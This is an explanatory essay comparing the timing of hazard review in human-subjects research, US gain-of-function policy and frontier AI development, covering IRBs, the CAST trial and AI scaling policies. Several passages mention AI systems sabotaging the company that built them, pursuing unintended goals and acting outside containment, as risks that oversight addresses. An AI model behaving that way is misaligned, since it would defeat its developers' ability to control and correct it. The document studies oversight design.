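# When in a research project hazard review should happen

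## Hazard review and the stages of a research project

In a hazard review, someone with the power to change, delay or stop a research project examines whether it could cause serious harm. Universities, funding agencies, journals, governments and companies all hold such reviews, but at different times. A university committee reads the plan for a drug trial before the first volunteer enrols, while a journal editor may send a virology manuscript to a security specialist months after the experiments end.

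A gate is a point in a project that work may not pass without approval. Early review puts the gate before the work begins, when there is only a proposal, a protocol or a plan for training an AI model. Late review puts it after the work is finished, but before publication or before a company offers a model to the public. Reviewers can also return to a project while it runs, or investigate only after something goes wrong.

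Three fields have built systems of this kind, with gates at different stages: research on human subjects, life-science research that others could misuse, and the development of frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

### Three kinds of harm

Some research hurts people while it is going on. The National Academies' *Regulatory History*, an account of US rules on human subjects, describes a 1963 study at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York, where researchers injected poor, elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. A review after the injections could not have undone them.

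Accidental escape reaches people who took no part in the research, as when a laboratory worker catches the virus under study and carries it home, or a sample leaks. Misuse requires another person, who deliberately uses the results of honest work to do harm. In the current life-science policy of the United States Government (2026), biosafety covers unintentional exposure and release, while biosecurity covers theft, diversion, misuse and intentional release. Dual-use research is research done for good ends whose results or products others could use to cause deliberate harm. Revill, Husbands and Bowman (2018) note in *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* that many efforts to govern it concentrate on pathogens. Misuse mostly follows the release of results, but a thief can copy a virus stock or the files of an AI model before publication.

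A single project can carry all three dangers, and the one that worries people most can change. Gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, first caused alarm because a published method might help an attacker. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the main concern later shifted from biosecurity to biosafety, and a series of serious safety lapses at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 contributed to a pause in federal funding for some of this work. An editor who holds back a paper may prevent misuse of the method, but it is then too late to stop a virus from escaping during the experiment.

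Frontier AI has roughly similar hazards. Users may misuse a model by getting its help with a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the risk framework of one leading developer, also covers sabotage by AI systems inside the company that built them, which can happen without a public release.

Committees that review human-subjects research focus almost entirely on harm to participants. In 1978 a national commission advised them not to weigh possible future harm from a study's results, and federal regulations still contain a similar instruction. A committee can therefore approve a study as safe for its volunteers without considering how others might misuse the findings.

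### How developers make a frontier model

Phrases like "before training" and "before deployment" sound exact, but each can refer to more than one moment.

Developers start by collecting and cleaning data. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

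In post-training, the next stage, developers may train the base model further on chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, and penalises the rest. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Any computation that produces or improves a model in this way is a training run. During a run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and they can test these before the run ends.

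The developer then connects the model to other software, such as filters, web access and tools that let it act over many steps. Internal deployment, or use within the company that made the model, often comes before public release. To release a model publicly, a company usually either keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers use the model over the internet, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer continues to update the model after release, often through more fine-tuning.

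A review "before training" might come before pretraining, when there is no model to test, or before a round of reinforcement learning, when a capable base model already exists. A review "before deployment" usually means before public release, when employees may already be using the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, so a reviewer who tested only the base model would miss much of what the finished system can do.

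### Where the three systems came from

Human-subjects review grew out of abuses. In 1947 the judges at Nuremberg who condemned Nazi medical experiments set out ten principles for researchers, including voluntary consent, but these did not require a committee to review a study before it began. In 1966 the US Public Health Service required every institution that took its grants to set up a review committee. Of the committees in a survey covering 1969, 34 percent had never modified or rejected a project. Public anger then rose over two long-running studies. At the Willowbrook State School in New York, researchers injected institutionalised children with a form of hepatitis. In Tuskegee, Alabama, government physicians followed several hundred African American men with syphilis for four decades and left them untreated even after the discovery of penicillin. In 1974 the federal health department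 refused to support any human-subjects research without prior approval from a committee, now called an institutional review board (IRB), and Congress endorsed the rules in the National Research Act. The Belmont Report of 1979 supplied the ethical principles. According to the National Academies, an ethics committee had reviewed Willowbrook, and Tuskegee had apparently been reviewed too. Neither study stopped until the press reported on it.

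Life-science review began because scientists themselves were alarmed, before any known injury. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched its estimated danger. They worried mainly about accidents. Misuse became the main concern after the anthrax mailings of 2001, and in 2004 a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink described what it called "the dual use dilemma" and proposed that reviewers examine certain classes of experiment in advance. The committee also recommended a national advisory board, which the government set up. A dispute in 2011 over two papers on more transmissible bird flu led to federal policies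 in 2012 and 2014. The 2014 policy gave research institutions their own committee for dangerous life-science projects, the institutional review entity, or IRE.

Frontier AI developers wrote their own rules. The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a framework that December. Anthropic's policy was based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, the company's central promise was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Such frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends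 for the whole industry, reasoning that if one company paused, developers with weaker protections could set the pace.

### Who reviews, and when

In the United States the reviewers now stand at these points. AI developers' policies differ, and the last column follows Anthropic's.

| Stage | Human subjects | Life sciences | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Investigator | Investigator, joined by the IRE if the work might make a biological agent more dangerous | Company researchers |
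| Proposal and funding | IRB reads the protocol | Institution certifies the proposal; funding agency checks it; a federal third-party body advises on risky cases | Company leadership |
| Start of work | Gate: IRB approval before anyone enrols | Gate: investigator and IRE accept the funder's terms, including a risk plan | A designated officer approves relevant development decisions |
| Work in progress | IRB approves changes and rechecks riskier studies, usually yearly | Investigator continuously; IRE at least yearly | Company staff, with a risk report every three to six months |
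| Internal use | Seldom applies | No separate gate; the risk plan can restrict access to laboratories and materials | Company decides; it publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| Release | No hazard gate; journals usually ask for evidence of IRB approval | Journal editors, at their discretion | Chief executive and the designated officer |
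| After release | Federal Office for Human Research Protections investigates complaints | Funders can withdraw money and bar offenders for up to five years | Company monitors use; outsiders check about once a year that it followed its procedures |

The life-science column describes a system that is not yet fully in place, since institutions have until January 2027 to set up the required committees. The human-subjects system is much more settled. A federal office organises it and local boards run it, as CSU Channel Islands' *The Origin and Role of IRBs* explains.

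Some of the reviewers in the table cannot stop a project. The federal third-party body in the life sciences makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers when a risk report covers models above a high threshold and the public version omits important information, but those reviewers publish comments and have no veto. The 30-day rule for internal models also doesn't hold up use, because employees may be using the model before the analysis appears.

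US policy deliberately gives government little part in the release of life-science results. A 1985 presidential directive, still the basis of that policy, leaves fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and makes classification the means of control where national security requires it. This leaves journals to check for hazards before results are released. According to Revill and colleagues, Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization told a 2018 workshop that publication is the last chance to catch problems, and that a dual-use problem that reaches a journal points to earlier failures of oversight.

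### Collingridge's dilemma

Moving a hazard review earlier or later involves a trade-off that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young enough to control, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The usual explanation, given in the law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that early technologies are still changing and their effects show only as people build, deploy and come to depend on them.

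Collingridge thought some control was still possible if people favored decisions they could later correct. That meant keeping several options open, watching for error, and avoiding commitments that are hard to reverse. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

Collingridge had whole technologies in mind. For a single project, the dilemma depends on how fast the people running it learn what harm it could do and how fast they lose the ability to prevent that harm. If they learn first, a late review is better informed than an early one, but if they lose control first, a late review is useless, however much the reviewers know by then.

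Researchers in a drug trial can no longer control the harm to a particular volunteer once they have given the dose, and the protocol already contains much of what a reviewer needs to know. Both facts favour review before the trial starts. But volunteers enter a few at a time, so stopping a trial halfway still spares the rest. An effective review in any of the forty years of the Tuskegee syphilis study would have helped the men who were still alive.

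A gain-of-function experiment is a harder case because an investigator can only estimate beforehand whether an altered virus will spread more easily. By the time the experiment answers that question, the virus exists and could escape. Publishing the method is a separate loss of control, because nobody can take it back once others have read it.

The timing of hazard review is more debatable for frontier models, because a developer can test a checkpoint while the weights are still on its own machines. Virologists have no close equivalent. The developer then gives up control in steps, as the model becomes available to employees, then to customers whom the company can still cut off, and then, if the company publishes the weights, to anyone with a copy. People who expect tests to reveal a dangerous ability before employees start using the model can accept a review late in the project. Those who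 think the tests will miss it, or that a model could do serious damage without leaving the company, want an earlier review.

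## The case for review before work begins

A review before work begins can still prevent all of the harm a project could cause, including harm done during the research itself. At that point, no volunteer has taken the drug, the altered virus does not exist, and there are no model weights to steal. If a committee had refused the 1963 plan to inject hospital patients with live cancer cells, none of them would have been injected.

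A plan is also easier to change than a project already under way. Suppose a virologist intends to work with a live pathogen and a reviewer suggests a weakened strain. At the proposal stage, the virologist only has to rewrite a few pages, but a year into the project, the same change could mean discarding all the data collected so far. By then a doctoral student needs a paper from the project, the laboratory has spent much of the grant, and its head has described the early results at conferences. Reviewers know what a refusal would destroy, so they will probably want stronger evidence of danger to stop a half-finished project than to turn down a proposal.

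A funder can reject a proposal without proving much, because nobody has a right to a grant and good proposals often fail. Review panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, currently discuss only about 30 to 35 percent of applications, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of changes to research rules. An applicant rejected because of a hazard loses the weeks spent writing the proposal. It is much harder for a government to stop a finished paper from being published, and US policy on fundamental research discourages it from trying.

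The case for early review assumes that reviewers can recognize a project's dangers from its plan, which critics doubt. It also assumes that someone other than the researcher controls something the project needs. In the United States, institutional review boards control access to human subjects, while the government's newest life-science policy relies mainly on control of funding.

### How an IRB approves a study

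The Common Rule is a set of federal regulations from 1991 that about twenty US departments and agencies apply to the human-subjects research they conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for drug trials, whoever pays for them.

A researcher who wants to test a new blood-pressure drug sends the IRB a protocol, which sets out who will take part and what will happen to them. The researcher also sends the consent form, the advertisements for volunteers and, usually, a summary of what earlier tests of the drug found. The board has at least five members, who must include a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution.

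The level of scrutiny depends on the risk. Some low-risk work, such as many anonymous surveys, is exempt. If a study carries minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine medical examination, the chair or another experienced member can often approve it alone, but only the full board can refuse it. The drug trial would go to a meeting. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one non-scientist, and a majority of those present must approve it.

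Before they approve the trial, the members have to find that it meets all of these criteria:

- The design is sound and exposes people to no unnecessary risk, where possible by relying on procedures that patients are undergoing anyway.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefit to the participants and to the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of participants is fair.
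- The researchers will obtain informed consent and document it, unless the rules allow a waiver.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will monitor incoming data for signs of harm.
- Where appropriate, they will protect privacy and keep data confidential.
- People who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children and prisoners, have extra safeguards.

Early review suits human-subjects research so well because researchers decide nearly everything on this list in advance and can write it down. A board member can read the starting dose in the protocol and ask for a lower one. The protocol also describes how researchers will watch for side effects that are not yet known, and the board can reject a trial that has no good way to detect them.

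The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. For the drug trial, it might exclude people with kidney disease or insist on a plainer consent form. It can also send someone to watch the researchers obtain consent. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot overturn a refusal.

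Federally funded research that needs IRB approval may not begin until the institution has certified to the funding agency that the board approved it. The Common Rule allows for projects that don't yet have definite plans for human participants when they are funded, for instance because those plans depend on animal studies. The agency may make the award and the laboratory may do the animal work, but no person can take part until the IRB has approved a definite plan. This requires review before anyone is exposed to harm while letting the rest of the project go ahead.

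### The US policy on high-risk life-science research

An IRB does little to protect the neighbours of a laboratory that is altering a virus. In the life sciences, the requirement for review before work begins comes from a United States Government policy dated July 20, 2026, which the White House released on July 28.

It bans federal funding for two kinds of research. The first kind is dangerous gain-of-function research. To meet the definition, the work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system. The second kind is any research conducted in countries of concern, or conducted abroad by institutions or individuals of concern.

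Potential dangerous gain-of-function research is a category below the first ban. It covers research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes but does not clearly carry a substantial risk of it. The test is whether people with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The government may fund this middle category, but only after a review with several steps.

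Review starts before the funding application, when the investigator decides whether the proposed work falls into either gain-of-function category and attests to the answer in writing. Universities are building this step into their own paperwork. At the University of Michigan, investigators answer biosafety questions on an internal approval form, and some answers automatically bring up a self-assessment for gain-of-function features. Biosafety staff receive the result and can advise on next steps. An officer designated by the institution must also certify, under penalty of law, that each federal application is accurate.

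If the work might qualify, the investigator and the IRE complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before they submit the proposal. The IRE must have at least five members with enough life-science expertise to judge such work, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to add members of the local community.

Because most applications never come close to an award, the investigator and the IRE write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan only once a funder is seriously considering the project. The plan must include changes to the experiment that keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on who can enter the laboratory. It may also commit the researchers to telling a journal's publisher about the work before they submit a manuscript, so that an early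 review can set the terms of a later one. The policy states that the plan is "not a plan on how to allow for" dangerous or potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which is confusing because elsewhere the policy allows the latter after review.

Both documents then go to the independent third-party review body, a single committee that serves all the federal funders. It is only partly independent, since the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials, though they too must be free of conflicts of interest. The policy calls for expertise in fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement, and lets intelligence agencies contribute information. The committee must judge whether the modified project stays out of the banned category. It should send the funder a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", so the deadline is not binding.

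The head of a funding agency can request an expedited review, which takes 30 days or less, after consulting two senior White House officials. The likely benefits of the research must exceed the risks, and the research must be either necessary for responding to a declared public-health or agricultural emergency or critical to national security.

The funder then decides whether to make the award. An investigator who accepts it also accepts a duty to stop and report if the work turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

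The weak point is the first step, where an investigator who wrongly answers "no", by mistake or on purpose, avoids the IRE's analysis and everything that follows. The policy has two checks against this. Funding agencies must check the attestations for every proposal they are considering and identify hazards the applicants missed. The review body may also randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. If it audited the full 25 percent, a laboratory that wrongly answered "no" on three proposals would have about a 58 percent chance of an audit on at least one of them (1 − 0.75³). But the policy sets no minimum audit rate. It also doesn't require the audit to come before the award, so the review body may discover a false answer only after the experiment has begun.

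The penalties may deter more people than the audits do. Violators can lose funding, and the policy also makes compliance material to the government's decision to pay. This is the language of the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue for up to three times what a false statement cost it.

A review tied to federal funding has little effect on anyone who doesn't need that funding. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must evaluate all their life-science research against the policy's definitions and report each year any gain-of-function work that others fund. A company that takes no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would require further legislation. The policy also excludes purely computational work, such as designing a new biological agent,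 unless an entity of concern is involved. The review applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

### What the policy replaced, and which deadlines have passed

The policy replaced one from 2024, which had superseded three others, from 2012, 2014 and 2017, according to *USG Policy Oversight DURC PEPP* from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a shift from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. An investigator could check a list in minutes, but must now forecast whether an experiment might have one of seven outcomes and whether society would suffer badly if it did. The new approach can catch a dangerous experiment on a microbe that nobody thought to list, but it relies much more on the judgement of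 the person filling in the form.

An executive order of May 5, 2025 gave OSTP 120 days, until early September, to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The replacement came more than ten months late. In the meantime, it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

The new policy has its own deadlines, which run from July 20. Funding agencies had 90 days, until October 18, to set up the review body. The policy gives two different periods for issuing guidance to institutions, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in the section on implementation. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the agency is using the shorter period, so its guidance was due on November 17. The deadline for institutions is still ahead, in January 2027.

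Harvard Medical School's list, which has entries as late as November 16, still showed NIH's guidance as pending and the research that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous as paused. NIH says the pause will end once agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. Missing guidance alone would keep the pause in force, so the pause doesn't show whether the review body met its October date. The National Science Foundation was at an earlier stage. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reports that the foundation's draft award rules replace the phrase "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function" and were open for comment until November 27. So in mid-November, nearly four months after the release, the government had a detailed procedure for early review, but NIH investigators with flagged projects could not yet use it.

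### Early review of AI research

Stanford University has tried withholding funding from AI projects until they complete an ethics review. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues, 2021) describes the process, which was meant to cover the long-range effects of a study's results because institutional review boards (IRBs) disregard them. Much AI research has no human subjects, so an IRB would not normally look at it.

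The university's institute for human-centred AI made the review a condition of its grants. Applicants wrote a short statement on the risks their project posed to society or to particular groups within it, and on how they would reduce those risks. After the institute had judged the proposals on merit, a panel of faculty from different disciplines read the statements. The panel could accept a statement or send the researchers questions and suggestions. The institute released each team's money only after the team had completed the review.

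In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It had planned from the start to talk with all six large-grant teams. It went back to ten of the seed-grant teams, three of them more than once. The concerns it raised most often included harm to minority groups and dual use. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent thought it had influenced the design of their project.

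That is encouraging but not very strong evidence that early review can change research plans. The survey was small, the people who ran the scheme also evaluated it, and there was no comparison group. The researchers were describing their own plans, and nobody has measured whether the changes prevented any harm. The panel eventually supported every proposal, so the first year does not show how it would handle a project that should not go ahead. The institute kept the requirement for later rounds of grants.

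Frontier developers pay for their training runs with money from investors and customers, and no outside funder reviews a proposal for each model. Their closest equivalent to early review is their own planning. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should do most of this planning before the final training run. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk.

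Campos and colleagues give two reasons for reviewing hazards before work begins. First, some protections take a long time to build, especially strong containment, meaning security that keeps outsiders from stealing a model and keeps the model from acting outside its limits. A company that waits for test results before starting on them may have a dangerous model and nowhere safe to keep it. Second, commercial pressure tempts managers to compromise on safety to meet a release date, and this temptation is weaker well before deployment. Campos and colleagues also appeal to companies' self-interest, arguing that early groundwork leaves less to delay a company once the model is ready.

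The groundwork starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They found that no AI developer had explicitly set one as of early 2025. The company then works through, step by step, how a model could cause harm, and turns the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. One threshold in each pair is a level of danger, usually something the model can do, and the other is how good the protections must be once the model reaches that level.

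In one hypothetical example, a model that solves 60 percent of the tasks in a test of hacking skill triggers a requirement. The company must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. Any two of risk tolerance, capability and protection determine the third. In practice, few protections work against the gravest risks, so the main thing a developer can adjust is how capable it lets the model become. If it cannot reach the required level of protection, it has to pause development.

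A company can set all these numbers before there is a model to test. It can also estimate which thresholds the new model will cross with scaling laws, equations that predict a model's performance from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. That gives engineers time to prepare the matching protections.

Campos and colleagues think that, even after planning, developers must measure the model's abilities during training, because the forecast may be wrong, and let testers search freely for dangers that nobody had listed. Their example of something a plan could miss is the long context window, which lets a user give a model a lot of text at once. A risk plan might assume that a model can help with biological weapons only if it learned the relevant facts in training. With a long context window, the model can pick them up from documents that the user supplies, so the company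 has to revise the plan.

The proposal has two weaknesses as a form of hazard review. The first is that nobody outside the company can refuse. Campos and colleagues try to make up for this with a chief risk officer who challenges the managers but does not make the risky decisions, oversight by the board of directors, and internal and external auditors. These people could do a lot of good in a company that wanted to hear from them, but none of them is as free to refuse as a funder, who can decline to pay.

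It has also become hard to say which training run is the final one, since post-training and updates continue long after pretraining. A risk plan written before pretraining might describe a much weaker system than the one the company ends up with, so a developer that took the advice seriously would have to redo its forecast before each large round of reinforcement learning.

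## The case for repeated review while work is under way

Reviewers approve a project based on its plan, but projects change as the work proceeds. A clinical team may want to try a higher dose, or a virologist may switch strains because the first one grew badly. Supporters of repeated review argue that even a careful first reviewer lacks some of the necessary information, because it emerges only during the work.

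An experiment can become more dangerous even though nothing in the laboratory has changed. For example, if a vaccine against a virus stops working, an experiment on that virus becomes riskier, even if the protocol is exactly what the committee approved.

### Fixed dates and triggers

Reviewers can return on a fixed date or when a particular event occurs. With a fixed date, the review happens even if nobody notices or admits a problem. But with yearly reviews, a hazard can go unexamined for almost a year, and one that appears at a random time goes unexamined for six months on average. Reviewers also find nothing new in most scheduled reviews, which tempts them to skim.

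A trigger, such as an injury or a worrying test result, can bring reviewers back within hours. It works only if someone anticipated the event and someone notices it when it happens. The person who would notice it is often the researcher whose project would stop. A trigger also fails if people can't agree on whether the event has occurred, which turned out to be a serious problem for AI developers.

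### Continuing review of studies on people

The Common Rule allows review to be scheduled by time or tied to a study's progress. An institutional review board (IRB) sets a review interval that suits the study's risk, and for riskier research this can't exceed a year. The board may choose a shorter interval, such as three months, or ask to see results from the first few volunteers before any more enrol. It can also suspend or end its approval at any time. Since 2019, most minimal-risk studies have no longer needed this continuing review.

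Researchers must also go back to the board between these dates. They need approval for any change to the study, unless they must act at once to protect participants from a hazard. They must also promptly report "unanticipated problems". The federal Office for Human Research Protections applies that term to an event that is unexpected, at least possibly related to the research, and a sign of greater risk than people had recognised. The event doesn't have to hurt anyone, and one of the office's examples is the theft of a laptop that holds sensitive data about participants.

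Neither route works well when a drug raises the death rate without obvious signs. In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. Each board hears mostly about the patients at its own institution. And when someone with heart disease dies during a heart trial, the death isn't unexpected.

Large trials often have a data monitoring committee, a small group of clinicians and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. At planned points, its members compare results between the treatment groups without showing them to the investigators. Under 2006 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, the committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides. In practice, a sponsor would find it very hard to continue after a warning that its drug was causing deaths.

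Repeated looks at the data raise the committee's risk of a false alarm. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the members stop the trial as soon as the difference between the groups passes the usual 5 percent test of significance. With one look, they have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced looks the chance rises to about 14 percent, and with ten to about 19 percent, because random variation has more opportunities to produce a significant difference.

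Committees commonly deal with this by requiring much stronger evidence at early looks. For a single look, the difference must be at least 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much such differences vary by chance. For five looks, a widely used rule called the O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires 4.56 times the standard error at the first look, 3.23 at the second, and so on down to 2.04 at the last. Many committees accept weaker evidence when the drug appears harmful.

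### A trial that stopped early

In the 1980s doctors often gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack. These patients tend to have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those with more of them are more likely to die suddenly. Both drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so many cardiologists expected them to save lives. The US government funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test this. The investigators randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, which should have favoured the drugs.

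In April 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping both drugs. Follow-up had averaged ten months in a trial that the investigators had expected to run for years. They published these figures in the *New England Journal of Medicine* later that year:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

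The difference in overall death rates is 4.6 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 22 patients on the drugs. That is roughly 3.9 times its standard error of about 1.2 points. If the drugs had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. The trial had its own stopping rules, but under the five-look boundary described above, a difference of 3.9 standard errors would be enough to stop at the second look, though not at the first.

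An IRB that read the protocol in 1987 had good reason to approve it. The drugs were already in use and affected the heartbeat as their makers claimed. A year later, local boards would still have had little chance of detecting the harm, because the 78 deaths were spread over many hospitals and nobody there knew which patients had taken a drug. Only a group that could see all the deaths, sorted by treatment, could have found it.

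The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, which had not shown the same pattern. They stopped that trial too, in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

This is close to the best repeated review can do. It depends on a comparison group, reviewers who lose nothing by stopping the work, and harm that occurs gradually and in countable events, as these deaths did.

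### The duty to halt gain-of-function research

A virologist usually gets no such series of small warnings, because a single experiment can reveal the danger. Stopping then still prevents further experiments on the virus and limits how many people handle it.

The U.S. government's July 2026 policy lists three situations in which federally funded researchers should stop work. The situations differ in how firm the duty to stop is and in who must be told.

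| What the investigator finds | What the investigator does |
|---|---|
| A project that never went to the federal review body may now be potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Should halt, complete an initial risk-benefit analysis with the IRE, and inform the funder |
| A project that the body did review has become riskier, because the research or its context has changed | Should halt and notify the IRE, the institution's designated officer and the funder, to settle whether the plan needs changes or the project needs another review |
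| Any project may now be dangerous gain-of-function research | Must halt immediately and notify the same three within 24 hours |

The word "may" in the last row means that the duty begins with suspicion, so an investigator can't wait for a second experiment to confirm the first. That row is also the only one with a deadline.

The policy also requires the IRE to check, at least once a year, whether the investigator is following the risk mitigation plan and whether its measures are still appropriate. The funder must review and approve any change the IRE makes to the plan. The policy dates only from July 2026, so no project has yet spent a full year under it.

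The yearly check can pick up neglected safeguards, but it would be a slow way to discover a more transmissible virus. The system relies on the investigator to report that, and the investigator has strong reasons to explain an odd result away, because reporting it stops the experiment and may end the grant if the result holds up. An investigator who fails to "recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous research risks the policy's usual penalties, whether they hid the danger or honestly overlooked it. This may make careful people more careful, but it could also discourage someone who recognizes a danger late from reporting it at all.

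This arrangement has no equivalent of a data monitoring committee, whose members see the results as they come in and have no stake in them. A university could ask a virologist from another institution to read results from its riskiest projects every month, but the policy doesn't require it.

### When AI developers counted computing power

AI developers adopted repeated review early. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early comparison of three companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies typically scheduled evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. All three also set conditions for halting development.

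The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Because the first rule was tied to compute, it called for more frequent tests when the company scaled up training faster.

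Anthropic intended its tests, run at every fourfold increase in effective compute, to give warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level. A company that tests at that interval can't cross a sixfold gap without testing at least once on the way. This reasoning is sound as long as somebody can design a test that gives warning that early.

Other developers chose different intervals. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

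*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the same period, argued that the smaller interval between tests might be wiser. It cited research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. On that evidence, a model's risks could conceivably change over a threefold increase or less, which would fall between two of Anthropic's tests. The argument shows only a possibility, since in-context learning was a surprise but not itself a danger, but the interval between safety tests should still allow for surprises.

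After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own rule. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests had not been designed to give the sixfold margin. The company said its methods could not predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so staff would not have to rush.

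The three-day delay was trivial, but the missing margin was more serious because the fourfold interval had no other justification. Anthropic was right that a hurried test can be worse than a late one, since a model that performs poorly in a bad test looks safe.

### Anthropic's change from thresholds to risk reports

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold at which the company would have to make a formal case about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. But Anthropic also said that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached this threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the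 model reached the threshold.

The comprehensive rewrite of the policy came two weeks later. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around the old thresholds and used biology as its example. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

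When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. That dealt with its own models, but the company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Hardly anyone was persuaded when the company could say only that it wasn't sure.

The other main reason was that one company might not be able to build the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic pointed to a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organisation, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could technically have kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

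Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. They cover what its models can do, how the models might cause harm, what protections are in place, and how much risk remains. They must also discuss any gap between those protections and what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. A separate roadmap lists safety goals, which the company describes as public targets it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

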